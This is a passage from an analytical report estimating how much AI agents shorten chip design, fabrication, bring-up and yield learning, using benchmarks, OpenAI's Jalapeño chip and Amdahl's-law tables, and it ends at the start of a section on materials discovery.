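After these checks, a forecaster still needs a number. One simple method is to keep only part of the claimed gain:

> discounted speed-up = 1 + m × (claimed speed-up − 1)

The multiplier m depends on the type of evidence. Percentage reductions in time first need converting to speedup factors, so "56% less time" becomes 1/0.44, or about 2.3. The ranges below are judgements informed by the studies above but not calculated from them.

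| Type of evidence | Multiplier m | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial on people's own work | 0.7–1.3 | It may miss the keenest users or not apply to other teams |
| Randomised trial on a task the researchers chose | 0.2–0.6 | The task may suit AI |
| Users' own estimates | 0–0.5 | METR's developers believed in a gain that wasn't there |
| Counts of output, such as lines of code or designs | 0–0.4 | Chen and Stratton found 30% more code but at most 12% more finished work |
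| A seller's figure with no published method | 0–0.2 | Any of the checks might fail |
| A study whose own institution disowns the data | 0 | There is no evidence left to discount |

Anthropic's eightfold figure is a count of output, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Discounting the claimed gain of 7 (8 minus 1) gives a speed-up between 1 and 3.8, with a midpoint of 2.4.

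Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a similar number by a different method. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend about half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa lowered this to a central estimate of about 2.5 because AI-written code tends to be longer and some of it is barely useful.

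In a survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Treating that figure as users' own estimates implies an actual gain of 1 to 2.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also describes a true fourfold gain as very unlikely.

The multipliers don't correct for measurements that ended too early or for hours of work mistaken for calendar time. Correcting for those errors requires calculating how long each stage of the project takes. Suppose the design team in the 24-month project got the same gain from AI, and all of it shortened the design stage. If that stage went 2.4 times faster, the project would take 20.5 months, a speed-up of 1.17. If the team planned around the headline figure of eight times faster, it would expect to finish in just under 19 months, a speed-up of 1.28. The forecasts differ by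 less than two months because most of each pass is building and testing.

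## Chip design up to tape-out

Until tape-out, engineers do almost all chip design on computers, so an AI agent can work on any stage without waiting for a factory. If AI is shortening the design of physical products, the effect should appear here first.

Measuring how much AI shortens chip design requires a baseline, and the commonly cited figure of 18 to 36 months for a leading-edge chip is imprecise. Krishna and colleagues use it for the time to market in one passage and for the time to tape-out, which comes months earlier, in another. Companies seldom publish how long each stage took.

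### From specification to sign-off

A project starts with a specification that sets out what the chip must do and its targets for speed, power and size. Architects then decide how many processing units the chip will have, how much memory sits beside them and how data travels between the two.

Logic designers turn that plan into register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit computes and stores on each tick of its clock. During verification, engineers compare the code's simulated behaviour with a trusted reference. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that verification is often estimated at over half of total spending. Verification costs so much because engineers cannot patch a chip after manufacture. For a 2-nanometre chip, a set of the masks that a foundry uses to print the circuit costs more than $30 million, according to the same paper.

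Software then converts the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and layout engineers turn the netlist into geometry. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers divide up the chip's area, plan the power supply, place the gates, build the network that distributes the clock signal and route the wires. Before tape-out, engineers carry out sign-off, checking that signals arrive on time, that the shapes obey the foundry's rules and that the layout matches the netlist.

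These stages overlap. Verification runs alongside coding and continues during layout, so it takes up a smaller share of the schedule than of the budget. If the team finds during layout that a signal arrives too late, it may have to change the code, then verify and lay out that part again. Krishna and colleagues call such late changes the most expensive and painful part of the process.

### Logic code and verification

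AI agents can now write large amounts of RTL code, and the best recent test of how well they do it is *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026). Four agents, using OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Astra 6 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, built accelerators, which are circuits that run a small language model, on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The agents could debug against public tests, but a design was accepted only if it also passed hidden ones.

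The evaluators accepted 48% to 61% of attempts, depending on the agent, and the agents used 24 to 31 hours per accepted design. Agents succeeded in 48% to 79% of attempts, depending on the task, when they adapted a working accelerator to a new model, but in only 26% to 40% when they built a full-size one from little more than a description of its connections. Most commercial projects start from an existing design, so the higher range is probably the better guide to them.

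The hardest errors to find were in stored values. A language-model accelerator saves results that later steps reuse, so a wrong value can leave the current output correct but corrupt an output several steps later. When the tests showed only wrong outputs, the evaluators accepted 144 of 384 designs. When the tests showed the first wrong stored value, the evaluators accepted 295, and each accepted design took half as many agent-hours. A company could get much of that gain by building better test tools, without waiting for a better model.

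Wang and colleagues then retested 69 accepted designs under new conditions, such as a reset in the middle of use or a slow memory. Forty-five failed at least once within the 32 steps that their original tests had covered. The 69 designs failed only 85 of 2,208 test sequences, but a company that found such a fault after tape-out might have to pay for new masks. When the agents tried to make correct designs faster, 571 of 1,536 attempts did not end with a correct design.

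Agents therefore shorten coding more than verification, and extra checking uses up some of the time they save. Faster agents will still have to wait for software to run. One full round of tests and synthesis (the conversion of code into gates) takes 162 minutes on one of the benchmark's smaller reference designs, so a 12-hour attempt allows fewer than five rounds.

### Timing and physical layout

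AI was used for chip layout before it was used to write logic code. In 2021 Google researchers published a method in *Nature*, later named AlphaChip, in which a model learns by trial and error where to place a chip's large blocks, mostly memories. They reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those of engineers, and Google later used the method for its own AI chips. Other researchers could not reproduce the advantage and found conventional software competitive. Google's team replied that these critics had skipped the training on earlier designs that the method depends on. *Nature* reviewed the paper and did not retract it.

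Even an undisputed success would have shortened only one step of one stage. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) criticises AlphaChip and similar methods for this narrow focus, because a choice that looks good at placement can cause trouble at routing. Language-model agents might handle such dependencies between steps better, since they can read the reports from one step and go back to change another.

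So far AI agents have managed timing closure on some small designs. Timing closure means changing a design until every signal arrives within its clock cycle, and it is a good test because it links the code to the layout. In *TicTacBench*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rewrite the code of 30 small circuits that were too slow. The best agent, based on GPT-5.4, fixed 16. The agents could run a quick timing estimate but not the slow full layout, and designs that passed the estimate often failed after layout. On a large chip, an engineer who trusted the estimate would have discovered the problem weeks later.

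Layout engineers control their software through scripts, and AI models often get the scripts slightly wrong. In *PDAGENT-BENCH*, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote a correct script on the first attempt 42% of the time for one commercial layout tool and 46% for another. In about 92% of the models' failures, the command was right but the settings were wrong. This is probably because the software is proprietary, so few examples of its scripts appear on the public web.

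Li, Tang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro instructions and sample scripts that senior engineers had written, and its first-attempt success rate with one commercial tool rose from 19% to 80%. Access to the software's manuals alone raised it to 60%. Forecasters should therefore be careful about treating a low benchmark score as a sign that a milestone is distant, because a few months of expert work may be enough to raise the score.

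Completing a whole layout is harder. With the same instructions, the agents took ten open-source designs from netlist to finished layout in an older 28-nanometre process. Six of the ten met their timing targets with no remaining design-rule violations. The largest of the six had about 41,000 cells, the standard building blocks of a layout. The three biggest designs, with 270,000 to 1.5 million cells, still had 19, 125 and 85 violations. The agents skipped the check that the layout matches the netlist, because the system doesn't support it yet. A large AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, far more than any of these designs.

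In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (July 2026), Deng, Chen and colleagues tested three agent designs and four models on the same path, from RTL code to the final layout file. The agents worked on a small open-source processor, using commercial software and two timing targets. Each run was scored on design quality, stages completed and cost. Expert instructions helped with individual subtasks but did not ensure that agents finished the whole flow. Many failures in physical design came from commands that work in one version or mode of the software but not in another. Among agents that got equally far, design quality per unit of runtime and cost differed by a factor of up to 141.

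### Whole designs without people

Verkor's Design Conductor, the agent that designed a small processor in 12 hours, went through all of these stages. It wrote a design proposal, which a subagent reviewed by tracing instructions through the processor one clock tick at a time. The agent then wrote and tested each module separately before assembling the processor.

The agent checked the processor against Spike, a standard simulator of the open RISC-V instruction set that the processor uses. It ran the same programs on both and compared the stored values and memory accesses. At one point the third stored value was wrong, and the agent traced the error to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump. Once the tests passed, it used timing reports to choose between the versions it had laid out.

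The evidence that the processor works is its agreement with Spike on a set of test programs. Commercial verification teams also measure how much of a design's possible behaviour their tests exercise, and the retested designs in *AIChipBench* show that a limited set of tests can miss faults. The agent also made mistakes of judgement. It sometimes treated hardware code, in which everything happens at once, as if it ran line by line. In another case it began rebuilding the processor's structure instead of first looking for a simpler explanation. Without a numerical target for instructions per clock tick, it sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects remain essential.

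The second version of Verkor's agent, which used models released in April 2026, produced a more original design. In about 80 hours it designed an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google algorithm that compresses a language model's working memory. It started from a page of goals and worked out the specification and architecture itself. Some people in the industry had objected that the first agent's models might have seen open-source processors in training. That objection is weaker here because Verkor knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant.

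Testing was still limited. The agent laid out the design for an FPGA, but the system tests ran in simulation. Verkor had few simulation servers, so the main test covered a context of only 64 tokens. Verkor suggests that more servers would allow tests of 32,000. Verification and timing closure used the most computing, as they do for human teams. Verkor found that human review of the agent's work was the main bottleneck.

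FPGAs let engineers test a chip design on real hardware without having a foundry make the chip. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, the worker agents' recorded activity included 115 simulations, 40 complete FPGA builds and 4 runs on a physical board.

An agent that can do each stage of chip design separately may still fail at the whole process. *CLOSER-Bench* (2026) tests for this by comparing agents' results on three tasks: specification to verified code, code to layout, and the full path from specification to layout. Its budgets allow only 3 to 20 full layout runs because each run is slow and expensive. An agent that reaches a good design by trying hundreds of layouts would do badly on the benchmark and would be no use to a company with a deadline.

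### What the software vendors offer

Most chip companies will get their AI from their software vendors, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. These vendors' older AI products tune existing design software. According to Li, Tang and colleagues, Synopsys's DSO.ai searches for good placement, clock network and routing settings, and Cadence's Cerebrus applies what it learned on earlier designs to new ones. Both search within ranges that people define.

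The newer agents write code and scripts, run the software and respond to the results. Siemens describes its Fuse agent as covering the work from architectural exploration and RTL coding to physical sign-off. In July, Siemens (2026) announced agents that run for long periods and check their decisions against the company's physics-based software throughout. These checks are a sensible response to the errors in the benchmarks, since a fault found only at the end gives an agent little useful feedback. But wide coverage does not by itself shorten a project. All About Industries' *Agentive AI in EDA* expects the effect on design cycles to depend heavily on the customer's software, data and working practices.

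Vendors and researchers often describe AI chip design tools by levels of autonomy. Synopsys uses a five-level scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. At level 5, which is full autonomy, agents plan and carry out the work and people set the goals. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) puts AI that optimises single tasks at level 2 and agents that run the flow from code to layout at level 3. The levels describe who does the work, not how long it takes or how large a chip the system can handle.

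### How much did AI speed up Jalapeño?

Jalapeño, the chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom, is the strongest commercial evidence of faster chip design. OpenAI counts nine months to tape-out in November 2025, starting in about February, so its figure probably leaves out some of the early thinking about the architecture. Shan and colleagues count 16 months from the first hiring, which is the fairer figure to compare with other projects. If the usual 18 to 36 months runs to tape-out, 16 months is a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.3 times.

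OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI helped the team explore possible implementations, shortened the design, measurement and verification loops, and improved the arithmetic circuits. According to OpenAI figures reported by Shan and colleagues, AI assistance made the vector units 8% smaller than the team's initial versions and the matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic, 10% smaller. OpenAI did not specify the operating conditions.

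OpenAI says smaller blocks let it fit more computing into the chip "on schedule". At least part of the benefit was therefore a better product by the same date, and the smaller blocks do not show that the team finished sooner.

Several other things could explain the speed. OpenAI credits Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon and close cooperation between its own software and hardware teams. Shan and colleagues mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team, although they also take the schedule as evidence that AI is accelerating chip design. They suggest that starting from scratch may have helped too, because the chip didn't have to run older software. Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer with less success. Both have plenty of money, and Microsoft has had access to OpenAI's models, so neither money nor AI is enough without the right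 team.

As a rough estimate, suppose AI doubled the speed of stages that would otherwise have taken 40% of OpenAI's design period. By Amdahl's law, AI would have sped up the whole period by a factor of 1.25, so without it the period would have lasted a little over 11 months instead of nine. The project would then have taken about 18 months from the first hiring instead of 16. That is at the fast end of the normal range, about what a well-funded, experienced partnership might expect without AI.

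The 40% and the doubling are assumptions. AI's true share could be larger, but probably not by much, because the team finished the design with models from 2025 or earlier, which were considerably weaker than those in *AIChipBench*. For the same reason, Jalapeño is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI will design its next chip.

### Have better tools shortened chip projects before?

Chip design software has improved every year for decades, so its history can help test whether faster tools bring earlier products. Siemens and the Wilson Research Group survey the industry every two years. In their 2024 survey, 14% of custom chip projects achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first chips from the foundry were good enough for production without another tape-out. That was down from 24% in 2022 and was the lowest share in the survey's history of about two decades. Over the same two years, the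 share of projects that finished behind schedule rose from 66% to 75%.

DSO.ai and Cerebrus were both on sale before the 2022 survey. If they had saved a lot of time and nothing else had changed, fewer projects should have been late. Rising design complexity most likely offset the time saved. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* describes a "Productivity Gap", in which design complexity grows faster than people's ability to handle it, despite AI's success at individual tasks. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year plan by researchers from universities and industry, still describes AI as changing over months and hardware over years.

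The survey measures lateness against each project's own plan, and managers who expect better tools to save time may set shorter schedules. Actual cycles could therefore have shrunk while more projects were late. The mix of companies may also have changed, with more newcomers designing their first chips. The fall in first-silicon success is harder to explain by shorter schedules, because a flaw counts as a flaw whatever the schedule, although a rushed schedule makes flaws more likely.

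AI agents could still shorten chip projects, because they could take over most of the work between design steps, whereas earlier tools made engineers more productive at single steps. But teams used those earlier gains to design harder chips, and competition among AI chip makers gives them a strong reason to do so again. Forecasters of elapsed time should therefore assume that some of any new gain will go into harder chips instead of shorter projects.

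### A stage-by-stage estimate

The table applies Amdahl's law to a hypothetical leading-edge project that takes 24 months from specification to tape-out. The months are assumptions about how long each stage holds up the project after allowing for overlap, so verification gets a third of the time even though it accounts for over half of the cost. The speed-ups are judgements, informed by the benchmarks and Jalapeño, about what a well-equipped team could achieve with present agents after allowing for the extra checking. The last column assumes a future in which agents do the coding, verification and layout ten times faster, while people still settle the architecture and approve the final checks at today's pace.

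| Stage | Months | Present agents, low | Present agents, high | Future agents | Main limit at present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | 5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1 | Judgement about what to build |
| Logic code | 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 10 | Faults that pass the first tests |
| Verification | 8 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | Slow simulation and human review |
| Physical layout | 6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 10 | Rule violations on large designs |
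| Sign-off | 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1 | Final checks and approval |
| **Whole project, months** | **24** | **22.0** | **14.5** | **8.7** | |
| **Whole project, speed-up** | | **1.1** | **1.7** | **2.8** | |

The present range, 1.1 to 1.7, depends little on how the months are divided among stages. If verification took 12 of the 24 months and every other stage took one month less, the range would be the same. It depends more on how much agents speed up verification. If they saved no time there, the high estimate would fall to 1.3, because verification would take more than 40% of the shortened project.

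These figures assume the team designs the same chip it would have without AI. If it uses half the months saved to make the chip larger or more efficient, the high estimate falls from 1.7 to 1.25. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that better verification would avoid a second fabrication run after tape-out.

Even the future agents in the table would make the project only 2.8 times faster, because architecture and sign-off would still take seven months. A tenfold speed-up would require finishing the whole project in about ten weeks. People would have to decide what to build much faster, or leave more of that decision to the agents. Companies would also have to trust automated checks enough to send a design to the foundry with very little review, even though its masks cost tens of millions of dollars.

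## Chips after tape-out: fabrication, bring-up and production

After tape-out, the foundry makes the masks, builds the circuit on silicon wafers and packages the finished chips. Engineers test the first chips, often correct the design, and wait while the foundry increases production. OpenAI says designing Jalapeño took nine months, and it planned for another 13 months between tape-out and first deployment.

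### Why a wafer takes months

A fab, or chip factory, makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It builds the circuits in layers and prints each pattern by shining light through a mask. According to EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers, the steps are much the same for every mask. Machines clean the wafer, add a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, expose it through the mask, etch away the unwanted parts, strip off the coating and inspect the result. An advanced wafer can go through up to 1,400 steps.

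Because the work is so repetitive, fabs measure their pace in days per mask layer:

> wafer cycle time = number of mask layers × days per layer

The average fab needs 1 to 1.5 days per layer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. In 2017 Robert Leachman, a Berkeley researcher who studies factories, counted 40 to 50 layers for a 28-nanometre chip and 80 to 85 for a 7-nanometre one. Leachman said fabs had become much better at running their machines, but chip complexity had grown even faster, so each wafer took longer.

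Machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light have since slowed the growth in layers, because one EUV exposure can replace several exposures on older machines. Cycle times are still long, at over 100 days for modern processes according to 3DTested's *TSMC's First 3nm ICs in Q1 2023, 3nm Extended Node Incoming*. Van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025) gives 120 days as typical for 2 nanometres, the most advanced generation now in volume production. Cutting up the wafer, packaging the chips and testing them can take another six weeks, according to industry figures that EmbeddedRelated quotes, so a 2-nanometre chip can take more than five months to make once the foundry has started on it.

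AI chips may wait longer for packaging, because the foundry has to mount the computing die beside stacks of memory on a shared base. TSMC, the world's largest foundry, told investors in July that its tight packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth (TSMC, 2026).

Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting for machines. In the simplest queuing model, if a machine is busy for a fraction u of the time, jobs wait on average u/(1 − u) times as long as they take to process. At 50% busy, the wait equals the processing time, and at 90% it is nine times as long. Real fabs schedule their work better than this model assumes, but they face the same trade-off. A fab could cut its cycle time sharply by accepting fewer wafers, but it would then earn less from its expensive machines.

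Fabs already give some wafers priority. Wafers travel through the fab in lots, often of 25, and a priority lot goes to the front of the queue at each machine. Each priority lot makes the other lots wait longer, so a fab can run only a few.

Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry competing on speed, promises a 2-nanometre cycle time of 50 days, or 15 days for priority lots. Ordinary fabs process wafers in batches at some steps, so wafers wait for a batch to fill, while Rapidus processes every wafer singly. Slides by Ishimaru of Rapidus show simulated cuts in cycle time of up to 60% from single-wafer processing and smaller lots. The simulation comes from a paper published in 2000, and Rapidus plans mass production only in 2027, so 50 days is still a target. Even so, these figures suggest that much of the usual 120 days results from fabs' choices about cost.

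### Bring-up and corrected versions

Bring-up is the first testing of real chips. Engineers power them on, check the clocks and the links to memory, start running software, and compare the results with the simulations. They can work around some faults in software, but others require a corrected version of the chip, with new masks for the changed layers and another fabrication run.

The length of that trip depends on which layers change. EmbeddedRelated describes foundries storing partly processed wafers before adding the last layers of wiring, and one chipmaker could finish such wafers in as little as five weeks. A correction can start from these wafers if the fault lies only in the upper wiring, but a fault in the transistors means starting again from blank silicon.

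Jalapeño's first chips probably reached OpenAI's laboratory around May 2026, since Shan and colleagues reported three months of bring-up by late August. That was about six months after tape-out, roughly the time mask-making, fabrication and packaging normally take. In June, OpenAI announced that engineering samples, early chips made for testing, were running AI models at the clock speed and power planned for production.

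By August the foundry was making a second version, B0. Shan and colleagues report that it delivers about 25% more performance per watt than the first version, A0, and gives engineers a much better record of what happens inside the chip. A0 already ran at its target speed, so B0 seems intended more to improve the chip than to fix a failure. B0 still needs months in the fab. If its wafers started in July or August and took 120 days plus six weeks, the finished chips would arrive between December and February.

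AI seems to have helped more with the software in bring-up than with the hardware. The team had a simulator that matched the real chip to within 5%, so programmers could test code without waiting for time on a sample. OpenAI says its coding agent helped the team get good performance within two months from three openly available AI models that were not in the original production plan. For some parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. OpenAI does not estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

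According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia finished the tape-out of its Rubin chip in October 2025, a month before OpenAI finished its own, and Rubin systems were starting to ship by August 2026. That is about ten months from tape-out to first shipments, compared with the 13 OpenAI planned. OpenAI's slower pace is not surprising for a first attempt, since Nvidia has made many generations of such chips and had mature software.

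### The whole cycle for Jalapeño

In August, with production qualification still under way, OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026. OpenAI (2025) had set a similar target for the first racks, the second half of 2026. OpenAI does not expect large volumes until 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), and Shan and colleagues report that most of that year's output is due at the end of the year.

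The table uses these dates to show how much sooner Jalapeño would have arrived if its design had taken no time. It counts first deployment as December 2026, 13 months after tape-out, and volume as December 2027, 25 months after tape-out. The last column uses the 2.8-fold speed-up in work before tape-out that the hypothetical future agents achieved for a leading-edge project.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Months of design | Months after tape-out | Total months | Speed-up if design took no time | Speed-up if design went 2.8 times faster |
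|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial design | First deployment | 9 | 13 | 22 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Initial design | Volume | 9 | 25 | 34 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| First hiring | First deployment | 16 | 13 | 29 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| First hiring | Volume | 16 | 25 | 41 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The top figure, 2.2, is probably too high for later chips, because its 16 months include building a team from nothing. For a company that already has a team, 1.4 to 1.7 is the better range. A second chip could also take fewer months after tape-out, since the software would already exist, and that would raise the speed-up from instant design.

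Companies can overlap the development of successive chips, so a company could launch one every year even if each took three years. OpenAI's second generation was "deep in development" before the first had been deployed, and a third was taking shape. But this overlap means engineers design each new chip before they have seen how the previous one performs in everyday use.

Faster design also won't get a chip made sooner if the foundry has no capacity for it. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that TSMC now works with customers on new capacity at least two to three years in advance. A team that finished its design a year early might still have to wait for its slot.

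### Yield learning

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest model, defects land at random, and a chip of area A survives with probability

$$Y=e^{-AD}$$

where D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With one defect per ten square centimetres, about 90% of small chips of 1 cm² work. A die of 8.6 cm², about the largest that a standard lithography machine can print, works only 42% of the time. Halving the defects raises those yields to 95% and 65%. The fab would get 5% more small chips from the same wafers, but over 50% more of the large ones.

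This makes yield especially important for AI chips such as Jalapeño, whose computing die is close to the maximum size. Designers reduce the problem by letting a chip work with some parts switched off. Jalapeño allows this for its cores and channels, so its usable yield should be higher than the formula gives.

Yield learning means finding and removing the causes of defects. Engineers run wafers, measure them, look for patterns in the failures, adjust the machines and run more wafers. They need real wafers because hundreds of steps interact in ways that no simulation fully captures. A slightly uneven film may cause a fault only when another layer goes on top weeks later. A model also can't learn about a contaminant that no sensor has recorded, and some faults are so rare that they appear only when the fab runs thousands of wafers.

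Each round of this learning takes as long as processing a wafer. If engineers waited for complete results every time, a 120-day cycle would allow three rounds a year, a 50-day cycle seven, and a 15-day cycle 24. In practice they start new wafers before the old ones finish, and they test parts of the process separately. Transistors, for example, can be tested long before a complete chip would be finished. Converge Digest (2025) reports that Rapidus measured working 2-nanometre transistors 12 days after starting its first lot.

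Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* estimates that reaching a commercial yield after tape-out used to take three to six months and now takes about a year on advanced processes. One reason is that batch machines give every wafer in a batch the same treatment, which leaves engineers fewer settings to compare. Rapidus hopes to return to three to six months by using single-wafer machines, which let engineers treat each early wafer differently.

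### Existing and new processes

Developing a process, the full recipe for making chips at a fab, is a separate design cycle from designing a chip that uses it. Jalapeño is made on TSMC's N3P, a later version of the 3-nanometre process that TSMC put into production in 2022. TSMC had therefore done most of the work of raising yield before OpenAI's engineers began. The first customers of a new process must design while the recipe is still changing, and their early chips help the foundry find faults in it.

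New chip manufacturing processes take years to introduce and adopt. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process, N2, at the end of 2025, three years after the first version of its 3-nanometre process. Wei told investors that a customer needs two to three years to learn to use a new process fully, and another one to two years to raise production once the product is approved. In July he put the total at about five years.

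Wei was answering questions about competitors, and a foundry benefits if its customers think switching is slow. Jalapeño shows that a newcomer can be much faster on an established process, at least with an experienced partner like Broadcom. Five years is more plausible for a customer that wants the newest process as soon as it is available.

A forecast about chip design should therefore specify which process the chip will use. AI that designs a chip on N3P in a week would do little to speed up the arrival of the process after N2. To shorten process development, AI would have to choose better experiments or learn more from each wafer.

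### Fabs and lithography machines

Making many more chips eventually requires new fabs. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said building a fab takes two to three years and raising its output takes another one to two, for a total of three to five years. Rapidus has strong reasons to move quickly, and its schedule still fits that range. It broke ground in September 2023, started its first wafers 21 months later and aims for mass production in 2027.

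Companies can move these dates a little. TSMC has pulled forward its second Arizona fab, which it now expects to reach volume production in the second half of 2027, and is buying equipment earlier. It also builds facilities in parallel. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that the company aims to start mass production of N2 at five facilities in the first year, though even three at once would be highly unusual.

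New fabs also need EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML can make around 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, plans to add 30% for 2027, and is looking into another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). That would raise capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML intends to meet demand without new clean-room space, so part of this growth must come from using its existing factories better.

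SemiAnalysis once estimated that ten EUV machines could support about 15,000 wafers a month on TSMC's first 3-nanometre process, which needed 30 to 35 EUV exposures per wafer. At that rate, 65 machines would support nearly 100,000 wafers a month. Newer machines are faster, but memory makers buy many of them.

### What AI does in fabs today

Fabs have used machine learning for years, mainly in three areas. In defect analysis, models sort microscope images of faults and match them to the machines that probably caused them. In virtual measurement, a model predicts a property such as film thickness from a machine's sensor readings, so fewer wafers have to stop for measurement. In computational lithography, software works out before fabrication how to distort the pattern on a mask so that the light prints the intended shape. Faster computation shortens the wait for masks but doesn't change the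 120 days in the fab.

Chipmakers publish few measurements of how much AI helps their fabs. In January, Wei, TSMC's chief executive, estimated that AI had improved productivity in the company's own fabs by 1% or 2%. He told investors this without giving a method, and the estimate concerns how much the fabs produce, so it is little evidence of how long a wafer takes.

A small gain in machine productivity could shorten the queues considerably. In the simple queue model, if a machine that is busy 90% of the time becomes 2% more productive and the number of wafers stays the same, it is busy 88% of the time and the wait falls by a sixth. But TSMC has far more orders than it can fill, so it has good reason to use the gain to make more wafers instead.

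Rapidus has planned around AI from the start. It feeds data from each wafer into models that it expects to speed up yield learning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. It has not published a yield figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether this works.

### Would human-level AI speed up chip manufacturing?

Some fab engineers expect that manufacturing would barely speed up even if AI could do every desk job in the chip industry as well as a person and much faster, because desk work isn't what limits production. Advanced fabs already move and process wafers automatically, and people mostly maintain and repair the machines. Furnace steps, chemical reactions and reliability tests can't be hurried. Yield learning needs real wafers, and better planning wouldn't let ASML's suppliers grind mirrors faster.

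The argument is strong for the number of chips made in the next two or three years. Fabs that will open by 2028 are already under construction, and ASML plans 30% increases even though customers would buy almost anything it could make. Better planning might add something to those increases, but it seems unlikely to double them.

It is weaker for yield. If AI found the causes of defects in half as many rounds, a year of yield learning might shrink to six months. Large AI chips would benefit most, because their yield is so sensitive to defects. Manufacturers could then sell more working chips without adding lithography machines. TSMC's 1% or 2% is a poor guide to this, because today's tools mostly help engineers with separate tasks and don't run the investigation.

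The argument is weakest when applied to how soon a particular chip arrives. A company needs only a few wafers for bring-up, so the shortage of machines matters less, and time spent in queues could in principle be cut. Rapidus promises 50 days per trip through the fab, which would save 70 days. If Jalapeño's first deployed chips are the corrected version, the project has to wait for two trips, and saving 70 days on each would cut the 13 months after tape-out to about eight and a half. With instant design as well, the speed-up to first deployment would rise from 1.7 to 2.6, or to about 3.6 with 15-day lots.

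Most of that extra gain would come from paying for idle machines and single-wafer tools, which a foundry could do without any AI. AI might still indirectly give foundries a reason to do it. A company that spends a year on design may not pay much to save two months in the fab, but if AI shortens design to a week, the fab becomes nearly the whole wait and a foundry can charge more for speed.

Even so, a tenfold speed-up is a long way off. A tenth of Jalapeño's 22 months is 67 days, but an ordinary 2-nanometre wafer spends 120 days in the fab. If a lot took 15 days in the fab, and packaging and testing still took six weeks, only ten days would remain for the design, the masks and the bring-up, and the first version of the chip would have to work.

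## Materials: from predicted compound to qualified product

A chip team designs for a manufacturing process that a foundry already runs, but the developers of a new material also have to work out how to make it, first by the gram and later by the tonne. Software predicts a promising compound, then chemists synthesise a sample, measure it and adjust the recipe until the material's properties are good enough. Engineers then scale up production and take the material through qualification, the tests it must pass before a company may sell or use it.

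For a solid electrolyte, these stages take from hours to years. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory in Berkeley where robots make electrolytes inside a sealed box of nitrogen, because moisture in the air would ruin them. The robots spend about 76 minutes handling each sample, but each round of heating takes 21 hours on average.

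| Stage | What happens | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Software screens possible compounds | Under 80 hours for 32.6 million candidates |
| Synthesis | Robots mix powders and furnaces heat them | About 22 hours per sample |
| Measurement and optimisation | The laboratory tests each sample and changes the recipe | At least 26 days for 352 samples |
| Scale-up | A factory makes small industrial cells, then full-size ones | 2–5 years |
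| Qualification | Engineers test battery packs, then vehicles | 2–4 years |

The 26 days cover only furnace time and assume that the Berkeley laboratory kept both its furnaces full, with six samples in each. The prediction time comes from the cloud screening by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, and the last two rows come from SES AI's timetable. The laboratory rows add up to about a month, but SES AI allows five years or more for laboratory research. Most compounds fall short, so a team runs many such campaigns. It also has to build each promising electrolyte into cells and wait while they age.

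Perovskite solar cells took about 15 years to go from the first reported cell to Oxford PV's first commercial panels, even though chemists already knew perovskites, the family of crystals the cells are based on. A Japanese group reported the first cell in 2009, and Oxford PV shipped the first panels of its perovskite-silicon design in 2024.

### GNoME and the A-Lab

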